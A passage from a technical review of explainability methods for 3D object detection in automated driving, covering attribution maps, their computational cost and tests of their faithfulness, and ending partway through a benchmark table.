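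Another objection is that new methods bring useful results quickly, while foundational work may take years. The paper mostly asserts that the long-term gains will be larger. Engineers with a faulty detector and a release date may reasonably disagree, and the survey gives them some support, because most respondents said the imperfect methods had helped.

The last objection is that explainability could advance through practice ahead of theory, as deep learning did very successfully. The paper responds that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, rising prediction accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has no such measure. This is the paper's best argument, and it applies easily to 3D perception. A team that improves a detector can report a higher mean average precision on nuScenes, but there is no equally accepted metric for a better explanation.

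The evidence shows that definitions are rare and that users have difficulties, but not that missing foundations keep explanations out of vehicles. A better definition wouldn't make *OccAM's Laser* fast enough for a moving car or supply the computing resources that some respondents lacked. The paper also lists as an open problem whether explainability is necessary for validating a model at all. If it isn't, some companies may have had good reasons to skip it.

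### What SAFEXPLAIN ran

The European Union has funded at least two projects in this area: AIthena, on trustworthy and explainable AI for connected and automated driving, and SAFEXPLAIN, on cars, trains and spacecraft. SAFEXPLAIN ran from October 2022 to September 2025, and its public record shows how one large project used the word "explain".

According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project sought ways to "explain whether predictions can be trusted", which is different from explaining why the system made them. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months, describes software that adds information about confidence to each prediction. The software can indicate that the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears before a system trained only on people. It can also indicate that the model isn't reliable for a familiar-looking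 input, or that there is too little information, for instance because objects overlap.

The last of these warnings could be valuable when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked van, because a planner can respond to it by slowing down. It couldn't easily respond to a heat map. But the warning is a form of run-time monitoring and calibration rather than explanation.

By March 2024, the partners had moved the case studies onto NVIDIA Orin, an embedded computing platform. This was a real step beyond a desktop graphics card, because embedded hardware has much tighter limits on memory, power and timing. In June 2025 they presented a simplified core demo at a webinar. The announcement, HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems*, describes the demo's automotive, rail and space cases as "toy examples". insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) promised fully developed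 demonstrators for September.

The automotive demonstrator appeared that month. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes it as a system that drives a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A perception component detects lanes and objects. A decision component combines this information using fixed rules, brakes when necessary and issues collision warnings, and a controller operates the simulated car. A supervision component watches for anomalies and poor perception. An overlay displays the detections, the warnings and the system's state in real time.

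This is a complete chain from sensor data to braking, with a monitor attached, which is more than most of the papers in Kuznietsov and colleagues' review offer. The rules in the decision component should also be fairly easy to follow. If the car brakes, an engineer can trace which rule applied and which detection triggered it. The trace stops there, and the overlay description doesn't mention attribution maps or any other way to explain the detection itself.

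The rail case also relied on simulation. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* reports that IKERLAN, the Basque research centre responsible for the case, simulated the inputs and outputs of its algorithms to avoid buying expensive devices and recreating complex subsystems. The space company AIKO led the third case, on spacecraft autonomy in orbit.

SAFEXPLAIN's publications, like its demonstrators, suggest that the partners spent most of their effort on safety engineering. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists 13 publications, and only the project's overview paper has "explain" in its title. The titles are mainly about redundancy, uncertainty, timing and attacks, though titles are a crude guide to content. The partners also produced a catalogue of test scenarios for all three sectors, which exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue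 and Triggering Condition* (2025) makes freely available.

The automotive and rail cases were offline experiments on unusually realistic software and hardware. Starting offline makes sense because testing a new braking function on real pedestrians would be dangerous. But simulated data is cleaner than data from a wet street, and a simulator can't show whether a driver would understand a warning in time.

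The next stage has at least one clear case in 3D perception, the Aachen module that Beemelmanns and colleagues took into a prototype vehicle.

### Showing the pedestrian is not explaining the pedestrian

Automated driving itself has reached the third stage. Yeong and colleagues noted in January 2025 that Mercedes-Benz and BMW were bringing level 3 systems into series production, and that Waymo claimed level 4 for its driverless taxis. The driver's screen in a Tesla and the passenger screen in a Waymo taxi also show some of what the vehicle perceives, by drawing the road users around it.

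It is tempting to call such a picture an explanation. It does tell passengers something important, because a person who can see a pedestrian through the windscreen but not on the screen has reason to worry. But the picture is just the detector's output in a friendlier form. Here is what different displays would tell someone about the pedestrian at the kerb:

| On the screen | What the viewer learns | Does it explain the detection? |
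|---|---|---|
| A figure at the kerb | The system has detected a pedestrian there | No |
| "Slowing for a pedestrian" | Why the car is slowing down | No, it takes the detection for granted |
| "Unfamiliar scene, detection uncertain" | How far to rely on the detection | No, but it gives a reason for doubt |
| A map of the laser points and pixels that mattered | What evidence the detector used | Yes, if the map is faithful |

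The second row is probably what most passengers want, because it explains a driving decision. A map of laser points would be less useful to someone who wonders why the car has slowed down. The problem arises when a company or a regulator counts the first two rows as explainable perception. If the "pedestrian" is really a shadow, both displays will show a pedestrian with no sign of doubt, and neither will help anyone find out why the system made the mistake.

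SAFEXPLAIN's overlay combines the first and third rows. Its description gives the purpose as "debugging and explainability". The overlay makes the state of the system visible, which is one sense of explainability, but it does not show why the detector produced a particular box.

### What companies may not publish

All of these counts rely on published work, and companies have little reason to publish their internal tools. An engineer who uses a saliency map to find out why a detector confuses dumpsters with cars will fix the detector and move on. Writing it up would take time and reveal a weakness in the product. Also, if 77% of academic papers propose a new method, a manufacturer's routine use of an old one is unlikely to become a paper, however well it works.

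Some of this work occasionally becomes visible. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) came out of an internship at Tier IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software. The paper describes using a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to select data for 3D detectors based on concepts that people can understand. Current and former members of the company provided computing resources and technical guidance, according to the acknowledgements. The internship shows a company supporting explainability research at the development stage, which outsiders normally don't see, but it doesn't show that Tier IV uses the method in its products.

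The claim that few systems have been built is therefore weakest for tools that developers use in-house. A vehicle could also contain a run-time monitor that passes explanatory information to another component without outsiders knowing. Explanations for drivers and passengers are harder to hide, because customers would see them.

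## How attribution maps are computed for 3D detectors

An attribution map shows how much each laser point, pixel or grid cell mattered to a detector's output. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Occlusion methods delete parts of the input and run the detector again to measure how the output changes. Attention methods use weights that a transformer has already computed. These methods can produce quite different maps for a pedestrian at the kerb, and only some could finish while the car is still approaching.

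### Gradients

Let $y$ be the detector's "pedestrian" score for the box at the kerb, and $x_j$ one of the input numbers. The plain gradient is

$$a_j = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, gives this value for every input in one backward pass. To explain the distance instead of the class, a developer lets $y$ be the box's distance. The method requires the network's weights, and every step from $x_j$ to $y$ must be differentiable. Schinagl and colleagues point out that some LiDAR detectors don't meet this condition because their pre-processing sorts the points, which blocks the gradient.

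*Enhancing explainability of deep learning models for point cloud analysis* (Matrone, Paolanti et al., 2024) lists two weaknesses of plain gradients. The first is saturation. If the score is already close to its maximum, a small change to the head and shoulders barely affects it, so their gradient is near zero even if the detection would fail without them. The second is discontinuity, meaning the gradient can jump between two almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces these jumps by averaging the gradients of many slightly varied copies of the input.

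Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. It starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$a_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The attribution scores then add up to the difference between the detector's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. If the detector's confidence in a pedestrian is 0.82 for the real input and 0.02 for the baseline, the attribution scores sum to 0.80.

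The usual baseline for a photograph is a black image. This works because fading a photograph to black changes each pixel's colour but not its position. A laser point's position is the data, so shrinking its coordinates towards zero moves it towards the sensor. Halfway between the baseline and the real input, the detector would receive a half-size person about 12 metres away, which is a different scene from the original.

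In *XC*, Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022) avoid the problem by computing attributions for grid cells instead of points. PointPillars first turns the point cloud into a top-down grid of learned features, and they compute plain gradients and Integrated Gradients for that grid, with a separate map for each predicted box and its class. The cells stay in place, so a baseline of zeros makes sense. But on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, each cell is a column 16 centimetres wide and 4 metres tall, so the map can show that a pedestrian's column mattered but can't separate the head from the feet. Gu and colleagues also often found a few cells with very large scores well outside the box. The map doesn't show which of these may reflect real context and which may be noise.

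*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) keeps the points and uses a more local baseline. Its method, Saliency-LiDAR, takes the points in a region 1.5 times the size of the object's true box and moves them in 25 steps along straight lines between the region's nearest corner and their real positions. The rest of the scene doesn't change. At each step, the method runs the detector and keeps only the gradients for the predicted box that best overlaps the region. It combines the 25 results, fits every object's scores into a common 64 by 32 grid seen from above, and sums them over thousands of scenes, so the final map describes a class of object rather than one detection. For cars between 5 and 8 metres away, most of the positive scores lay along the edges of the box. Because the method needs the object's true box, it suits offline study. Flattening the scores also gives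 it the same column problem as Gu and colleagues' maps.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the input. It multiplies each channel's activation map $A^k$ by that channel's average gradient $w_k$, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part:

$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM takes little compute, but it gives each channel one weight for the whole scene, so a channel that responds to pedestrians highlights every pedestrian, even when the map is meant to explain only one. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an adapted Grad-CAM on the LiDAR detector SECOND. The map's highest-scoring point lay inside the box being explained in only 9.3% of cases. ODAM, a method for image detectors that keeps a separate gradient at each location, reached 90.1%.

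FFAM uses the 3D features inside the detector, before the detector flattens them to a top-down view. First it breaks the features into 64 recurring patterns, which tend to correspond to parts such as wheels or car roofs, and gives each voxel (a small cube of space) a value $V$ for how strongly those patterns appear in it. Then it takes the gradient of the chosen detection and sums its absolute values in each voxel to get $\omega$. The voxel's importance is the product of $V$ and $\omega$ after normalisation. Finally, FFAM gives each laser point a weighted average of the importance of up to 16 nearby voxels, because ordinary interpolation fails when most voxels are empty.

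FFAM's default map explains the whole detection by taking the gradient of the sum of the absolute values of all the numbers in the detection. As written, the formula adds metres to confidence scores, so a feature that shifts the box by 10 centimetres counts as much as one that changes the confidence by 0.1. FFAM can also produce maps for a single property, which avoid this problem.

### Deleting points and looking again

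*OccAM's Laser* needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. The main difficulty is choosing which points to remove from the input. Removing them one at a time would barely change the output, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

Schinagl and colleagues divide space into 20-centimetre voxels and keep or delete all the points in a voxel together. They rotate and shift the grid at random before each run, so neighbouring points don't always share a voxel and can get different scores in the final map.

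The chance of keeping a voxel depends on its distance $r$ from the sensor. A car 10 metres away fills about four times as many voxels as one 50 metres away. If the method deleted the same share everywhere, the detector would nearly always find the near car and nearly always lose the far one, and neither result is informative. The method sets the probability of keeping a voxel to

$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

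where $\rho(r)$ is the typical density of occupied voxels at that distance and $\lambda$ adjusts the overall level. At 25 metres, $P$ is 0.15. If the pedestrian at the kerb fills 20 voxels, about three survive in a typical run.

The detector then processes the thinned-out scan, and the method compares its new boxes with the original one. A new box scores zero if it has a different class or doesn't overlap the original at all. Otherwise its similarity to the original is

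$$s = c \times \max(1 - \Delta_{\text{pos}}, 0) \times \text{IoU}_{\text{size}} \times \max(1 - \Delta_{\text{head}}, 0)$$

Here $c$ is the new confidence, $\Delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the distance between the box centres in metres, $\text{IoU}_{\text{size}}$ is how well the boxes overlap once their centres and headings are aligned, and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the difference in heading in radians. If the pedestrian reappears with a confidence of 0.6, 30 centimetres out of place, with a size overlap of 0.8 and a heading error of 0.2, the similarity is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.27. The highest similarity among the new boxes is the result $S_i$ for run $i$.

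A person's front and back look much alike in LiDAR data. If the new box faces the opposite way, the product is zero for that run, even when everything else matches perfectly. The blended map for a pedestrian may therefore partly show what determines the heading.

After $N$ runs, each point gets the average similarity over the runs in which it survived, with $\omega_{ij} = 1$ if point $j$ was present in run $i$ and 0 if it wasn't:

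$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_{ij}}$$

With 3,000 runs, a point at 25 metres is kept about 450 times. The maps are very noisy at 100 runs, show the important regions at 300, and stop improving at around 3,000. The same runs work for every object in the scene, because the method can compare each original box with the same set of new boxes.

A lamp post on the far side of the street has no effect on the pedestrian's box, but the formula gives it a score of roughly the average similarity over all runs, not zero. Only the differences between points' scores are meaningful, so a display that colours the raw values will show a haze over the whole scene.

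Liu and colleagues found a lot of background noise in these maps. The top-scoring point lay inside the true box 94.6% of the time on KITTI, but only 69.1% of the time on the larger scans of the Waymo Open dataset. They suggest that 3,000 random masks cover too few of the possible combinations in a larger scan. They were comparing a rival method with their own and kept its standard settings, so more runs might have helped. A high score outside the box isn't always an error, because PointPillars uses cut-outs in the ground.

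### What the maps showed about the detectors

Schinagl and colleagues averaged their maps for cars as well as pedestrians and compared several detectors. All of them relied on the car's roof and little on its doors. PointPillars depended heavily on licence plates, which reflect the laser strongly. SECOND depended on them less, and PV-RCNN, which combines voxels with individual points, fell in between. When they retrained PointPillars without reflectivity values, the important points moved to the edges of the car, much as in SECOND. This result is useful to engineers because a detector that depends on licence plates might work less well when the plates are dirty.

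The detectors' resolution affected how much the A-pillars, the thin posts beside the windscreen, mattered. They mattered little to PointPillars, which works with coarse columns, more to SECOND, which uses voxels, and most to PV-RCNN. In the maps for PointPillars, the roof was most important for predicting a car's heading and the A-pillars for predicting its size.

FFAM produces different maps for SECOND's car detections on the same dataset. In its averaged maps, the four corners of the car dominate for almost every property, and the top of the car matters mainly for height. For pedestrians, both methods highlight the head and shoulders. The two teams' copies of SECOND may not be identical, but the methods also measure different things, since one deletes most of the scan and the other considers tiny changes to the intact scan. An engineer who used only one method would be confident, possibly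 wrongly, about what SECOND relies on in a car, and choosing between the two maps requires a test of faithfulness.

### Reading attention

The attention weights between object queries and sensor tokens come from a step called cross-attention. The network turns the query into a vector $q$ and each token into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight on token $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

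where $d$ is a scaling constant, and the query receives the sum of all $A_j v_j$. The weights are never negative and add up to one. To make a map, a developer takes the weights of the query that became the pedestrian's box and displays them over the image patches or grid cells.

A detector has several layers, each with several attention "heads" working in parallel, so there are many sets of weights. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) compared three ways to merge them on SpatialDETR, a six-camera, six-layer detector: averaging the heads in the last layer, averaging over all layers and heads, and taking the largest weight that each token received anywhere. Using only the last layer was clearly worse, because each layer concentrated on a different part of the pedestrian. Overall, the weights favoured the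 lower torso and legs, whereas the LiDAR maps favour the head and shoulders. These findings don't contradict each other, since both the sensors and the methods differ, but there is no single answer to which part of a person matters.

Two other methods combine attention with gradients. One multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score and keeps only the positive results. The other, Gradient Rollout, also tracks how queries influence each other. Both need substantially more memory and time than using the raw attention weights.

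A raw attention map belongs to a query, and the detector predicts both the class scores and the box from that query. A pedestrian's class, distance and heading therefore share one map. Multiplying the attention by the gradient of a chosen output ties the map to that output, but requires a backward pass. Raw attention could also help explain rejected candidates, because queries below the detection threshold also have attention weights, but the 2023 paper discards those queries.

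The attention weights capture only part of the computation. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value $v_j$ is small. The networks that process the raw data also mix information from each token's surroundings into the token, so the evidence behind a bright image patch may not come from exactly that patch.

When a detector uses several sensors, what its attention weights show about each sensor depends largely on which inputs the weights are normalized over. SpatialDETR normalizes each query's attention over all six cameras together, so the team could estimate each camera's share for a person standing where two views overlap. *FOMO-3D* (2026) computes attention for each camera separately and then averages the results. The weights for a camera that can't see the pedestrian still add up to one, so their total doesn't show how much that camera mattered. *Towards robust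 multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) describes a fusion step in which the queries come from image features and the keys and values from the point cloud. An attention map of that step would cover only the point cloud, even if the image features determined the class. The Aachen prototype also fuses camera and LiDAR data through attention, so the meaning of its sensor shares also depends on which inputs the weights cover.

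Some attention maps also reflect a limit of the sensor. In *FastBEVFusion* (2026), each LiDAR cell collects information from a top-down grid of camera features. The cell's attention falls on several grid cells along a ray from the vehicle, because the camera features carry no estimate of depth. The map would show the pedestrian's direction correctly but not the distance.

### What counts as missing

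Integrated Gradients and occlusion both need something to stand for missing data. A natural option for LiDAR is to delete points, and Schinagl and colleagues argue that neighbouring points often vanish together in real scans, when one object blocks another. However, deleting the points on a pedestrian simulates lost sensor data rather than a blocked or absent pedestrian. A blocking object would return points of its own, and if the pedestrian were absent, the laser would reach the ground behind. Deletion leaves a gap in the scanned ground with nothing to cause it.

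Other ways of perturbing points have other side effects. An earlier method for classifying single objects moved points to the object's centre, assuming that central points carry no information. Schinagl and colleagues object that a LiDAR can detect a driver through a car's side window, and that points on the driver may help identify the car. *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation* (2025) perturbs whole segments of an object, such as parts a person would recognise, and can shift their points instead of deleting them. *InfoCons* describes a family of methods that replace unimportant features with random noise. None of these methods is correct in general, so an explanation should state which one it used.

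Empty space is harder to score because it has no points to colour. *OccAM's Laser* can highlight the ground around the gap behind the pedestrian but can't score the gap itself. Using a grid helps only partly. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros always gives an empty cell a score of zero, since the cell's value doesn't change between the baseline and the input. A plain gradient can give the cell a non-zero score, which would mean that adding something there would change the output. Attention maps can also score an empty cell if the detector turns every cell into a token.

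Occlusion has a similar problem when a detector combines sensors. If the method deletes LiDAR points but leaves the camera images intact, the detector may still detect the object from the images, and all the LiDAR points will look unimportant. Deleting the same part of the scene from both sensors' data solves this but requires accurate alignment between the sensors.

Attribution is also harder when a detector uses multiple frames. If it stacks half a second of scans, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second leaves a trail 70 centimetres long. The trail spans three or four voxels, so deleting one leaves copies of the same shoulder in the others. Some detectors instead carry learned features forward from earlier frames. An attribution map of the current scan then leaves out evidence from those frames, unless the method treats the stored features as an additional input.

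### The cost for a moving car

Assume that the detector takes 25 milliseconds per scan and that the LiDAR delivers ten scans a second, one every 100 milliseconds. Then 3,000 masked scans take

$$3{,}000 \times 0.025\ \text{s} = 75\ \text{s}$$

or 750 sensor cycles. At 50 km/h, the car would be a kilometre past the pedestrian when the map was ready. PointPillars is faster than this assumption. Gu and colleagues give its speed as 62 scans a second, which works out at 48 seconds, close to the measured 50. With 300 masks and the 25-millisecond detector, the wait falls to 7.5 seconds, still 75 cycles. The runs don't depend on each other, so more hardware would help, but finishing 3,000 of them in one cycle would take 750 processors.

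The table's estimates for the other methods use the same assumption and treat a backward pass as taking twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb.

| Method | What it explains | Access it needs | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or Grad-CAM | One chosen output | Weights and internal features | 1 forward, 1 backward | 75 ms |
| Integrated Gradients, 25 steps | One chosen output | Weights | 25 forward, 25 backward | 1.9 s |
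| *OccAM's Laser*, 3,000 masks | Every box, whole or by property | Inputs and outputs only | 3,000 forward | 75 s |
| Raw attention | Every query, with all properties blended | Attention weights | None beyond normal detection | 25 ms |

The 75 milliseconds for a gradient cover only one output, so explaining the class scores of 20 objects needs 20 backward passes and takes about a second in total. Real implementations can be slower. In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2026) measured 0.54 seconds for G-CAME, a relative of Grad-CAM for 2D images, and found that G-CAME's maps were less faithful than those of slower methods.

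Raw attention is the only entry that easily fits within one cycle, but storing it takes a lot of memory. The Cross Modal Transformer's 56,400 tokens, with 900 queries, eight heads and six layers, would give 2.4 billion attention weights per scan, or nearly 5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Averaging the weights across heads as soon as they are computed cuts this to an eighth. Storing only the weights for queries that become detections would save more, but the detector can't identify those queries until the last layer.

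Attention suits use inside the car because it is faster to compute, while an assessor who receives a sealed detector from a supplier can use occlusion, which doesn't need access to the detector's internals. These advantages have no bearing on which map is more faithful.

### Segmentation and occupancy

Much recent 3D perception produces outputs other than boxes. LiDAR segmentation, for example, gives every point a class. *Explainable LiDAR 3D Point Cloud Segmentation and Clustering* argues that heat maps are redundant for this task because the output already consists of highlighted regions, and that perturbation, which means changing the input and observing the result, suits it better. The preference for perturbation is reasonable, but the redundancy argument is weak. The points labelled "person" are the network's answer, and the evidence for that answer may include the ground around them,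 so a map of the evidence would still be informative.

All three families of methods can be adapted to segmentation if the developer chooses what to explain. The developer can add up the "person" scores of all the points on a pedestrian and take the gradient of the total, or delete other parts of the scene and count how many of the pedestrian's points keep their label. Attention works only if the segmentation network is a transformer. Matrone and colleagues extended their explanation framework from object classification to segmentation and compared three networks on indoor and street scenes, so this adaptation is feasible offline.

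Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into voxels and estimates which are occupied and by what. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a benchmark that covers an area of 80 by 80 metres, with a height of 6.4 metres, in 40-centimetre voxels. That makes 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000 outputs. At 50 milliseconds per backward pass, computing a gradient map for each would take almost nine hours. But a pedestrian fills only about 20 voxels, and one backward pass can explain their combined score.

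Occupancy models also help explain missed objects. If a model misses a pedestrian at the kerb, it still outputs a score for every voxel there, and a developer can examine which inputs led the model to score those voxels as free. The developer has to know where to look but doesn't need a predicted box.

Newer designs complicate the explanations. The diffusion models in the 2025 paper reach their prediction through repeated sampling steps. Occlusion would have to repeat those steps for every mask and hold the randomness fixed, so that a changed result reflects the missing data. In *FM-Occ*, Zhai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that later decoder layers can discard correct class predictions from earlier ones, and gave each query a memory that carries information from layer to layer. Attention maps don't show what arrives through that memory, but gradients and occlusion take it into account.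 *Semantic Causality-Aware Vision-Based 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2025) adds a "causal" training objective to improve the step that lifts camera features into 3D. This raised accuracy by 1.2 points over one baseline. It might also improve explanations, because the gradients used to explain any camera-based model have to pass back through that step.

### Language models that read 3D scenes

Some models feed a 3D scene to a large language model, which answers questions such as whether the chair is to the left of the table. The output is text, so the natural target for attribution is the probability of the word "left". Occlusion needs little change. A developer deletes the chair's points and measures how far the probability falls, though each mask now requires a pass through a language model. Gradient methods also apply if the path from points to words is differentiable.

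Attention weights from the transformer language model are an imperfect basis for an attribution map because they refer to tokens that are far removed from the points. *SceneScaffold* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first groups the points into small clusters. One component selects the clusters that look most like objects, and others summarise the edges and regions of the room. Small attention modules then compress all this into a fixed number of tokens, some for objects, some for the layout and some for relations between them. The relation tokens draw on the object and layout tokens, so a weight on a relation token must be traced through at least two more sets of weights to reach the clusters. A cluster that the selection step dropped may have no score when weights are traced this way, even if dropping it caused the mistake.

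*The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic problem in the 3D language models it examined, which have attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of what they represent. A heat map would mark these as the most important parts of the room. The same models answered all four versions of a spatial question correctly, forwards and backwards, less than 10% of the time. Even if such a model's attention map highlights the chair and the table, that gives little reason to think the model identified which was on the left.

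## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

To choose between conflicting maps, such as those that FFAM and *OccAM's Laser* produce for SECOND, researchers change the input or the network and measure the effect on the output or the map. Several of these tests give a single number, which is easy to overinterpret.

### A deletion test on five cells

A deletion test removes parts of the input in the order in which the map ranks them and records the detector's score after each removal. Plotting the score against the share removed gives the deletion curve. If the map ranks the important parts first, the score falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. With $n$ parts, and $y_k$ as the score after removing the top $k$, the area is

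$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}$$

Suppose the scene with the pedestrian has only five cells, and a toy detector adds up the evidence in them. The ground behind the pedestrian, with its gap in the laser points, contributes 0.40. The head and shoulders contribute 0.20, the torso 0.12, the legs 0.08 and a lamp post nothing, for a total score of 0.80. A plausible map ranks the head and shoulders first, followed by the torso, legs, ground and lamp post, whereas a faithful map moves the ground to first place and keeps the rest in the same order.

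| Cells removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, plausible map | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, faithful map | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

For the plausible map, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.70, 0.54, 0.44, 0.20 and 0. They add up to 1.88, and dividing by five gives an area of 0.376. The same steps give 0.216 for the faithful map. Removing the cells in random order would give 0.40 on average, so the plausible map is only slightly better than a random order.

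A preservation curve, or insertion curve, starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked cells first, so a larger area is better. The plausible map gets 0.424 and the faithful one 0.584. This adds no information here, because the toy detector sums its evidence and the deletion and preservation areas always total 0.80. Real detectors don't combine evidence so simply. If either the body or the gap in the ground were enough for a detection, the deletion curve would stay high until both were gone, while the preservation curve would rise as soon as either was added.

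*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore combines the two measures by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.048 for the plausible map and 0.368 for the faithful one. It also uses a simpler measure, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the toy detector stops detecting the pedestrian after one deletion guided by the faithful map and two guided by the plausible one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds a test that removes the lowest-ranked regions first, which should do little harm if the map is good.

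The two curves can favour different methods. In a comparison for image segmentation, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that a method based on removing regions did best on deletion, while a gradient method did best on insertion, which tended to favour broader maps. The deletion test also removes regions, which gives the first method an advantage. *OccAM's Laser* would have the same advantage over a gradient method, so a win on deletion alone would be weaker evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

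Testing a 3D detector also requires a definition of the score. After each deletion the detector outputs a new list of boxes, and the tester has to decide which one, if any, is still the pedestrian. If the score is only the box's confidence, it doesn't reflect a shift of two metres into the road. A deletion area therefore applies to one property of one box, just as the map does. The area also depends on the starting score. Unless the tester divides by that score, a pedestrian detected at 0.40 gives a smaller area than one detected at 0.80, even if the maps are equally good.

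### Twelve properties, and which need people

Faithfulness is only one thing to ask of an explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences and sorted the criteria into twelve properties, the Co-12. They call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Applied to the pedestrian's map, the properties look like this:

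| Property | Question about the map | Test without people |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it reflect what the detector used? | Deletion curve, randomisation checks |
| Completeness | Does it cover enough to account for the output? | Keep only the highlighted points |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical maps? | Compare models with identical outputs |
| Continuity | Do similar scans get similar maps? | Add slight noise |
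| Contrastivity | Does "pedestrian" get a different map from "cyclist"? | Compare maps for different outputs |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use units that people understand? | Compare with labelled body parts |
| Compactness | Is it small enough to take in? | Count the highlighted points |
| Composition | Is the format clear? | Realism of generated images or text |
| Confidence | Does it include a reliable measure of certainty? | Compare stated and actual certainty |
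| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Simulated users |
| Coherence | Does it match what people expect? | Compare with the labelled object |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it? | Measure improvement after feedback |

In principle, every property has at least one automated test, but for a heat map, the tests for three properties are poor substitutes for asking people. The test for composition applies to generated images and text, the one for controllability needs somebody's feedback, and the third relies on a simulated user, who can't stand in for a test driver. A team could reasonably measure the other nine properties on its own. Finding out whether the map helps anyone spot an error requires tests with people.

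Most papers measured far fewer than nine properties. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 33% offered only examples, 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Most of the papers with quantitative tests covered only one or two properties. Coherence (whether an explanation matches expectations) was one of the two most commonly tested, ahead of correctness (whether the explanation is true).

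Localisation scores measure how often the map's highest-scoring point falls inside the object's box, or what share of the map's total score falls there. The adapted Grad-CAM's very low score in Liu and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that its maps often highlighted the wrong thing. But a high score isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the toy scene, the plausible map passes because its top cell is on the pedestrian, while the faithful map fails because its top cell is on the ground. Nauta and colleagues class such comparisons as tests of coherence, and the localisation figures for LiDAR detectors should be read as measures of coherence too.

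Compactness is usually measured as the share of the input whose score exceeds a threshold. A map that highlights 30 of a pedestrian's points is easier to understand than one that highlights 3,000. But those 30 may be the wrong ones, so compactness matters only after the map has passed a test of correctness.

Stability, the usual measure of continuity, compares the maps for two nearly identical inputs, for example by correlating their rankings. The tester must first check that the detector's output stayed the same, because the map should change if the output does. Consecutive LiDAR scans provide suitable pairs. A walking pedestrian moves about 7 centimetres between two scans in nuScenes, and if the important points jump from the head to the feet in that time, an engineer has reason to distrust the map.

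The test can be slow because it requires a new map each time. With 3,000 masks and the 25-millisecond detector assumed earlier, *OccAM's Laser* would take 12.5 minutes to compare ten noisy copies of one scan. Even with ordinary images, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used 1,000 for its faithfulness test but only 100 for its robustness and randomisation tests.

Randomisation checks test whether a map depends on the model. A tester can scramble the learned weights, or train a second network on shuffled labels, and check that the map changes. These checks exposed methods whose maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the picture without using the network. Nauta and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent it. They also recommend several random runs, in case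 two maps resemble each other by chance.

Raw attention fails the test of contrastivity by construction, because it gives every property of a box the same map.

### A benchmark whose text and tables disagree

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability* (*Journal of Imaging*, 2026) applied several of these measures to three kinds of 3D data: chest CT scans in four classes of COVID-19 severity, voxelised CAD models of 40 kinds of object, and point clouds scanned from real indoor objects in 15 classes, with 1,024 points per object. It compared Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, plain gradients and the attention maps built into a network called ResAttNet. ResAttNet couldn't process the point clouds, so only the other four methods were tested on them.

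"Correctness" in this benchmark is the area *over* the deletion curve, so higher is better. The results section reports that Grad-CAM came top on correctness for all three datasets, with occlusion last. The discussion reports that Integrated Gradients and occlusion consistently came top. Both can't be right. These are the mean values in the paper's summary table:

| Method | CT scans | CAD models | Scanned objects |
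|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.521 | 0.418 | 0.622 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.689 | 0.755 | 0.633 |
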